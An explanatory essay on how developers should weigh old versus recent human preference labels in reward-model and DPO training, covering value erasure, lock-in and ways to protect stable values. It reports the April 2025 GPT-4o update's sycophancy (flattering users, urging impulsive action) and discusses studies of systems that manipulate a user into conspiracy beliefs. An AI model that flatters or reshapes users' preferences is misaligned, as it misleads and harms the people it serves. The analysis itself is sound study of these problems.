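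The developer should therefore test the judge on pairs for which people's choices have changed, as well as on a random sample. People have to relabel some of the old data to find these changed pairs. Giving the judge a written description of the current standard, or some recent human judgments as examples, might help it apply that standard rather than the one it learned in training, and the same test would show whether it does.

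Model judges can also disagree with each other and filter out too many difficult prompts. Meta used both its reward model and Llama 3 itself to rate training examples for Llama 3, and the two often disagreed. Meta kept an example if either rated it highly. For coding, it first kept only answers that earlier versions of Llama 3 rated as perfect for correctness and style. This removed a disproportionate number of difficult prompts and lowered benchmark scores, so Meta revised some of the answers to the hardest prompts until they passed. A developer who drops every old pair on which a model judge contradicts the human label could lose difficult prompts in the same way.

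### A decision procedure

A developer with an old dataset can decide what to do with it in five steps.

1. Separate the labels by type. Old thumbs-up and scores need checking against recent absolute labels, because a higher acceptance threshold may have made them too generous. Comparisons can go straight to the next step.
2. Count the recent comparisons for each kind of request. If there are few, the old ones should keep their full weight unless there is clear evidence against them.
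3. Measure disagreement. The same current judges label a random sample of old and recent pairs, and the developer uses the difference in agreement to estimate d.
4. Choose a treatment for each kind of request, using the table below.
5. Train reward models with and without the chosen treatment, and test both on current judgments of each kind of request.

| Result of the relabelling | If recent data are plentiful | If recent data are scarce |
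|---|---|---|
| No clear change | Keep old pairs | Keep old pairs |
| Scattered reversals | Keep old pairs with a weight of about 1 − 2d | Same, and collect new pairs if possible |
| Reversals mostly in one recognizable type of pair | Drop old pairs of that type | Relabel old pairs of that type |
| About half of preferences reversed | Drop old pairs | Relabel old pairs or collect new ones |

The table applies to reward models. For DPO, the developer should favour the latest pairs for each kind of request, even if no preferences have reversed, because the model's answers will have changed since the older pairs were collected.

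The third step is the least precise. If judges agree with 68% of the recent labels, a sample of 1,000 old and 1,000 recent pairs gives an estimate of d with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. That is enough to detect a large reversal but not to distinguish a change of 5% from none. For most rare requests, the developer will have too few pairs to measure even that well, and the choice will depend on coverage.

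Overall accuracy can hide large losses on particular batches or rare requests. Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from every batch when it tested the Llama 2 reward models, which makes it possible to check old and new batches separately. Rare requests need their own test sets too. If questions about medicines make up 2% of the test pairs, a loss of 20 percentage points on them lowers overall accuracy by only 0.4 points.

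## Does favouring recent judgments erase stable values?

Favouring recent judgments can erase a value that people still hold, but only when recent comparisons rarely test that value and something else in them rewards answers that violate it. A developer can prevent this with a modest number of new test cases. Choosing which values to protect is harder, because people's preferences change for good reasons, for bad ones, and sometimes because of the assistant itself.

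### The erasure argument

Suppose people once liked bulleted lists and no longer do, but have always objected to being deceived. Discounting by age reduces the weight of old labels about lists and deception equally. If recent comparisons contain plenty of lists and hardly any deception, the reward model learns that users no longer like lists. According to the argument, it also stops penalising deception, even though users still object to it.

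A single discount factor can't suit both changing tastes and stable values, because changing tastes call for a lower factor. Recent data may also contain few tests of deception, partly because earlier training worked. Annotators can reject a lie only if one of the answers contains one, which happens less often as assistants lie less. Newer data therefore provides less evidence that people value honesty, even though they care about it as much as ever.

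Less evidence for a value doesn't by itself weaken that value in the reward model. As with the old comparisons about medicines, giving every old label the same small weight doesn't change which answer those labels favour. The value weakens only if other labels train the reward model to prefer the other answer.

In an invented example, a developer collects 100 comparisons a month in which both answers are true but one agrees more warmly with the user. Judges pick the more agreeable answer 60% of the time. In another 50 comparisons a month, the user is mistaken, and judges pick the answer that corrects the user over the one that agrees 90% of the time. The reward model can't detect whether a user is mistaken, so it learns a single weight for agreement from all 150 comparisons. The more agreeable answer wins only 65 of them, or 43%, so the model penalizes agreement.

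After four years, the developer stops collecting comparisons in which the user is mistaken. If all labels count equally, the reward model's penalty for agreeing with mistaken users lasts another four years. With a discount factor of 0.9 a month, the penalty disappears in under seven months. The reward model then starts to reward agreement even when the user is wrong, although the judges' preferences have not changed.

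The value survives, however, if new data keep including examples of it. In the example, 25 comparisons a month with mistaken users would be enough to stop the reward model from rewarding agreement, whatever the discount factor, because every month would contain a balanced mix. The value also survives if the reward model can identify mistaken users and learn a separate weight for them, or if another part of training reinforces it.

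### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

New feedback can also weaken a check on an assistant's behaviour even when older feedback isn't given less weight. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

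OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the sycophancy to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and adds that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

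OpenAI's account doesn't give the weights of the signals, but an example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, while user feedback scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and user feedback has the rest, the frank answer leads by 0.4 points. If the primary signal's share falls to 60%, the flattering answer leads by 0.2 points, even though the primary signal favours frankness as strongly as before.

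OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from earlier the same week, says the company "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promises to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. A thumbs-up usually records how an answer feels at the time. Someone who enjoys hearing that their business plan is brilliant may rate that answer differently after losing money on the plan.

The episode is good evidence that immediate approval can reward flattery, since users in a small trial also seemed to like the new version. But it doesn't test the effect of giving older judgments less weight. "Short-term" here describes how soon after reading an answer people judge it, not how recently OpenAI collected the judgment. A thumbs-up from 2023 is as short-term as one from 2025, so a developer who gave both equal weight would have the same problem. The update included "fresher data", but OpenAI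 introduced it along with the other changes and doesn't report its separate effect.

Changes in how people used ChatGPT made its flattery a more serious problem. OpenAI says people were asking for deeply personal advice much more often than they had a year earlier. Flattery does more harm in those conversations than in a request to fix a spreadsheet, so a value can become more important even when people's commitment to it hasn't changed.

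### Which of a person's preferences should count?

Users who keep talking to a flattering assistant might come to prefer flattery. Their new labels would then be sincere and up to date, but partly a result of the assistant's influence. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this problem with a model in which a person's reward function can change, including through the AI system's actions. The developer then has to decide whether the system should maximize the evaluation of the person's earlier self, later self or some combination.

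In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or leave him alone. Before he is influenced, Bob values each such action at −100. Afterwards, he values it at +100. Suppose the system shows him conspiracy theories three times. The total depends on whose judgment counts:

| Judge | First time | Second time | Third time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
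| Bob as he was at the start | −100 | −100 | −100 | −300 |
| Bob as he is each time | −100 | +100 | +100 | +100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | +100 | +100 | +100 | +300 |

A system that maximizes Bob's satisfaction at each moment will therefore influence him despite his initial displeasure, provided it plans at least three steps ahead. One that maximizes his final verdict will influence him even if it plans only one step ahead. Carroll and colleagues compare the usual form of RLHF to this second objective, because annotators judge answers after reading them, when the answers may already have persuaded them.

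Neither keeping nor discounting Bob's old labels solves the problem. If he labels each of the three actions at the time, the data contain one objection and two approvals. Equal weights give the objection a third of the total, and a discount factor of 0.5 per step cuts its share to 14%. Discounting makes the system follow Bob's new preferences sooner, but both methods end up favouring conspiracy theories. The labels' dates don't show that the system caused the change.

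Always following Bob's first preferences would protect him here, but not if he were already a conspiracy theorist when the developer collected the labels. If he later lost interest, the system would try to revive it. Retraining at intervals might not help, because Bob would ask for more conspiracy theories each time. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him one, even though he was miserable.

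Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be useful. The most cautious one allows only policies that every version of the person considers at least as good as the system doing nothing. In Bob's case, the only policy it allows is leaving him alone.

These are toy examples with invented rewards, so they show what can go wrong but not how often it does. Carroll and colleagues also note that people help each other acceptably without a general theory of changing selves. Many changes in chat preferences may be unproblematic too. If a user tires of bulleted lists, a model can follow the new preference without wronging the earlier self who liked them. The difficulty arises when the earlier self would object to how the change came about.

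### Lock-in from old data and from new data

A common argument for discounting old data is that it can lock in outdated values. *ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses "value lock-in" to mean the entrenchment of biased values across a society, and contrasts it with moral progress, such as the abolition of slavery. An assistant that had learned the values of a slave-owning society and taught them to each new generation might have delayed abolition. Today's preference data may also contain moral blind spots.

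*ProgressGym* proposes that AI systems learn how values have changed and anticipate where they are going, because simply following the latest judgments would still reinforce the status quo. To test this, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues trained language models on text from each of nine centuries, from the thirteenth to the twenty-first, as stand-ins for people of the time. They compared methods that follow each century's preferences with methods that extrapolate from them. For example, if support for a practice fell from 60% to 50% over the last century, a straight-line extrapolation predicts 40% in the next century and 30% in the one after.

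Extrapolating two centuries ahead raised the best RLHF score on the task of matching future values from 23.3 to 29.5, but lowered the best DPO score from 31.7 to 30.1. Qiu and colleagues call their findings exploratory and say that the historical models reflect real trends in values only to a limited extent.

The measure of success is also a problem. *ProgressGym* makes no assumption about which direction counts as progress, so a method scores well if it comes close to later values, whatever they are. If a society had become crueller over the centuries, predicting the cruelty would have scored as progress. Discounting old preferences has a similar problem on a smaller scale, because it treats the newest judgment as the best guide regardless of why the judgment changed.

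Recent data can cause lock-in too. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) describe a feedback loop in which a model learns beliefs from its users, repeats them back to them and learns them again. Users treat the model as an independent source, so they count their own opinions twice and become more confident than the evidence warrants.

Their mathematical model has one AI system and N − 1 users, all trying to estimate the same quantity. Each user makes independent observations but also hears the system's estimate, which combines the users' reported beliefs. The system gives the users' reports a weight of λ₁, and the users give the system's estimate a weight of λ₂. Each time confidence travels from the users to the system and back, it is multiplied by

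(N − 1) · λ₁ · λ₂

If this factor is 0.9, each echo is weaker than the last and the group still finds the true value, but at 1.1 an echo grows to about 2.6 times its original strength after ten round trips, and the group settles on a false value with growing confidence. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 push the factor above the limit of 1. The limit isn't necessarily easier to cross with millions of users, because people may trust a source less as the group behind it grows.

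The evidence from real users is less clear. Qiu and colleagues analysed about 840,000 conversations between people and versions of GPT in WildChat, a public dataset. On moral, political and religious subjects, the variety of concepts in users' messages fell over time for GPT-4 but rose for GPT-3.5. Variety turned downwards when new versions of the models arrived. Among the most active users, the results for all six measures of variety were in the same direction, but only two were statistically significant. The researchers treat this as early evidence and can't say why variety fell.

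The model also leaves out some protections. People check facts elsewhere, and AI systems can learn from sources other than their users. The effect on questions of taste is harder to judge, because the theorem is about a quantity with a true value, and there may be no true answer to how warm a reply should be.

If the loop does operate, it gives developers a reason to keep some old judgments. People who labelled answers before they had used chat assistants much could not have learned their standards from the assistants. A sample of their labels would help a developer see whether users' standards have moved towards the assistant's habits. The sample couldn't show whether that change was a mistake, since people also learn useful things from assistants, such as how to spot a weak argument.

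### Are preferences the right target?

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues doubt that choosing between old and new preferences can settle these questions. They argue that preferences follow from people's values and reasons. Someone may choose a blunt answer because they value honesty, are in a hurry, or think the other answer was badly written, and the label is the same in each case.

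They also distinguish several ways in which preferences change. People learn new facts, reflect on what they want, adapt to what is available, deliberately develop new tastes, or simply drift. When someone learns that an answer they liked contained invented sources, their new preference is better informed, and an assistant has good reason to follow it. A discount factor gives the same weight to the new preference of someone who has got used to poor answers and stopped expecting better ones, even though that preference is not better informed.

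Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose replacing preferences with standards that suit the assistant's role. They note that annotators already apply such standards when a developer asks which answer is more helpful, harmless or truthful. On this view, a label is evidence about what a good assistant should do, so its age matters only if the standard has changed or people now understand it better. An old label about the ideal number of headings might lose most of its weight, but one showing that a good assistant corrects a user's mistake could keep all of it.

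The proposal leaves hard questions about what the standard should be. People disagree about when an assistant should offer unwelcome advice, and their views may change. Resolving such disagreements means asking people to judge cases, and those judgments can go out of date much as preference labels do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that society would have to negotiate the standards and don't claim to have a complete answer. Their distinction between questions about the user ("Do you like this?") and questions about the role ("Should an assistant do this?") is useful even if developers continue to train on preferences.

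*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) takes up their criticism and objects that current training methods treat preferences, and the values behind them, as uniform and static. NS-DPO allows for changing preferences by giving older pairs less weight, but it assumes that the latest preferences are the right target.

### How to recognize a stable value

To tell lasting changes of mind from temporary ones, the sociologists Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, compare two models of how a person answers the same survey question year after year. In both, y_t is the person's answer at time t, and ν_t represents whatever influences them at that moment.

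- Active updating: y_t = y_(t−1) + ν_t
- Settled dispositions: y_t = U + ν_t

With active updating, each influence permanently shifts the starting point for a person's later answers, whereas with settled dispositions, the person returns to a fixed baseline, U, after each influence passes.

The two models imply opposite treatments of old data. Suppose someone rates an answer 8, 8, 8 and then 4. If the influences average out to zero, active updating predicts a next rating of 4, and the three older ratings add nothing. If the person has a settled disposition, the best simple prediction is the average, 7, and all four ratings count equally. The discount factor γ should therefore be 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

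A single change of answer, however large, is consistent with both active updating and a settled disposition. Three rounds of questions are enough to begin telling them apart, because the expected squared difference between two answers doubles when the interval between them doubles under active updating, but stays the same under a settled disposition.

Kiley and Vaisey applied their test to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American study, which the same people answered repeatedly between 2006 and 2014. Overall, the answers fitted settled dispositions better. Most apparent changes were temporary or due to measurement error. Lasting changes were somewhat more common among younger people. They were also somewhat more common in public behaviour, such as going to church, than in private attitudes.

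The questions covered subjects such as politics, race and free speech, and it is unclear whether judgments of chat answers would behave the same way. People have had only a few years to form opinions about chatbots, compared with decades for a subject like working mothers. The data may also cover too few years to catch some changes. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) cites growing evidence from longer-running surveys that attitudes and values change after major life transitions.

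Someone with no real opinion who answers at random around a fixed average also fits the model, so a settled disposition isn't necessarily a firm one. The developer would need to check both whether people return to a baseline and how consistently they answer.

Stability in individuals doesn't guarantee stability in society either. In 1972, more than 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later, so few did that the General Social Survey dropped the question. Even if most adults keep their opinions for life, such a decline can come from composition change rather than preference drift. For example, if 2% of adults are replaced each year, and 60% of those who die support a law but only 10% of those who come of age do, support falls by one percentage point a year.

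There is more reason to call a value stable if it persists from one generation to the next than if it persists only within individuals. But chat assistants haven't existed long enough to compare one generation of users with the next. A developer could compare age groups today, though any difference might disappear as the younger group grows older. Persistence also doesn't show that a value is good, since opposition to interracial marriage was presumably a settled view for many of the people who held it.

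Developers can better judge a preference's merit by asking whether people endorse it on reflection. A developer could show users a flattering answer and a frank one, explain what each left out, and ask again a week later. The developer could also ask whether users want an assistant to correct them even when they would enjoy the answer less. If people choose flattery in the moment but reject it on reflection, the developer has a reason to discount the immediate choice, however recent it is.

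Reflection fails as a test if the system's influence has also changed how the person reflects. Bob the conspiracy theorist may think carefully and still want more conspiracy theories. Comparing his answer with his own earlier answer, or with the answers of people who have used the system less, would at least reveal the difference.

### Ways to protect stable values

A developer could train separate reward models for separate values and give each its own discount factor. The total reward would be

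r(x, a) = c₁(x) · r₁(x, a) + c₂(x) · r₂(x, a) + …

where r₁ might score honesty, with no discount, and r₂ formatting, with a discount factor of 0.9 a month. The weights c₁ and c₂ set how much each matters for prompt x. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe separate models with weights that depend on the context, and Meta used separate reward models for helpfulness and safety in Llama 2. No published experiment appears to have given such models different discount factors.

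This method needs labels for each value. An overall preference for one answer doesn't show whether honesty or formatting decided it, so most old datasets would need relabelling before a developer could divide them up.

The value can also lose influence through the weights. If the developer fits c₁ and c₂ to recent overall preferences that seldom involve dishonesty, c₁ may shrink even though the honesty model is unchanged. OpenAI reported a similar problem in GPT-4o, where new signals reduced the influence of one that had discouraged flattery. To prevent this, the developer could set a minimum for c₁ or reject any answer whose honesty score falls below a limit. A limit would be stricter, since no other quality could make up for dishonesty, but it would block good answers that the honesty model wrongly scores below it.

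Written principles don't lose weight as new data arrive. They also let people outside the company see which values it chose and object to them. But a principle has no effect unless training and testing apply it. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the GPT-4o update. But OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, and it launched the update even though a few expert testers thought the model seemed "slightly off". It later said it would add such a test and treat problems of this kind as grounds for blocking a release.

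A protected test set is a collection of prompts that test whether a model upholds a value. The developer never trains on these prompts and runs each new model on them before release. Reliably detecting a fall in the share of acceptable answers from 95% to 90% would take about 430 independent prompts per model version, by the same formula as for a fall in a reward model's accuracy. This takes far less work than monitoring small changes in general preferences, because the developer chooses prompts that test the value directly.

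The test cases themselves need updating. A set from 2023 might check whether an assistant corrects a false date but not whether it flatters someone who is thinking of leaving a marriage. If the developer never replaces the cases, the model can pass the tests but fail in the situations users now bring to it. The developer could write new cases each year and keep some old ones for comparison.

Testing reveals that a value has weakened but doesn't restore it. To restore it, the developer can add newly labelled cases to each training batch, like the 25 comparisons with mistaken users in the invented example. Of the available remedies, this one answers the erasure argument most directly, because it adds the evidence that recent data are said to lack. Unlike a fixed rule, it also lets people show that they have changed their minds. But the judges must know the facts or have time to check them,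 or the new cases may reward persuasive falsehoods.

### Who decides what is stable?

All these remedies require someone to choose which values to protect. A company that chooses alone could present its own commercial or political preferences as lasting human values. For example, it might protect politeness about its products more carefully than frankness about their faults.

Using a single discount factor is still a choice, because it makes every value fade at the same rate and leaves the outcome to whatever questions users happen to ask. Carroll and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about changing rewards in general, arguing that any objective favours some of a person's possible selves over others. Realistically, developers will make this choice either openly or by default.

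An open procedure could involve more people than the developer's staff. OpenAI said after the rollback that it was exploring ways to bring "broader, democratic feedback" into ChatGPT's default behaviour. Someone would still have to decide who takes part and what happens when participants disagree. For instance, a majority of users may want an assistant to repeat a popular falsehood about a minority, and the people most affected may be few.

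A developer would reduce the risk of both erasing stable values and locking in outdated ones by protecting a value only with evidence that people endorse it on reflection and have done so over time, and removing it only with direct evidence that they no longer do. A lack of recent examples would not count as evidence for removal. To gather this evidence, the developer would ask the same people to judge the same saved cases at intervals, and would also add new cases and new judges. Each protected value would also need a review date, so that a mistake on the list would not become permanent.
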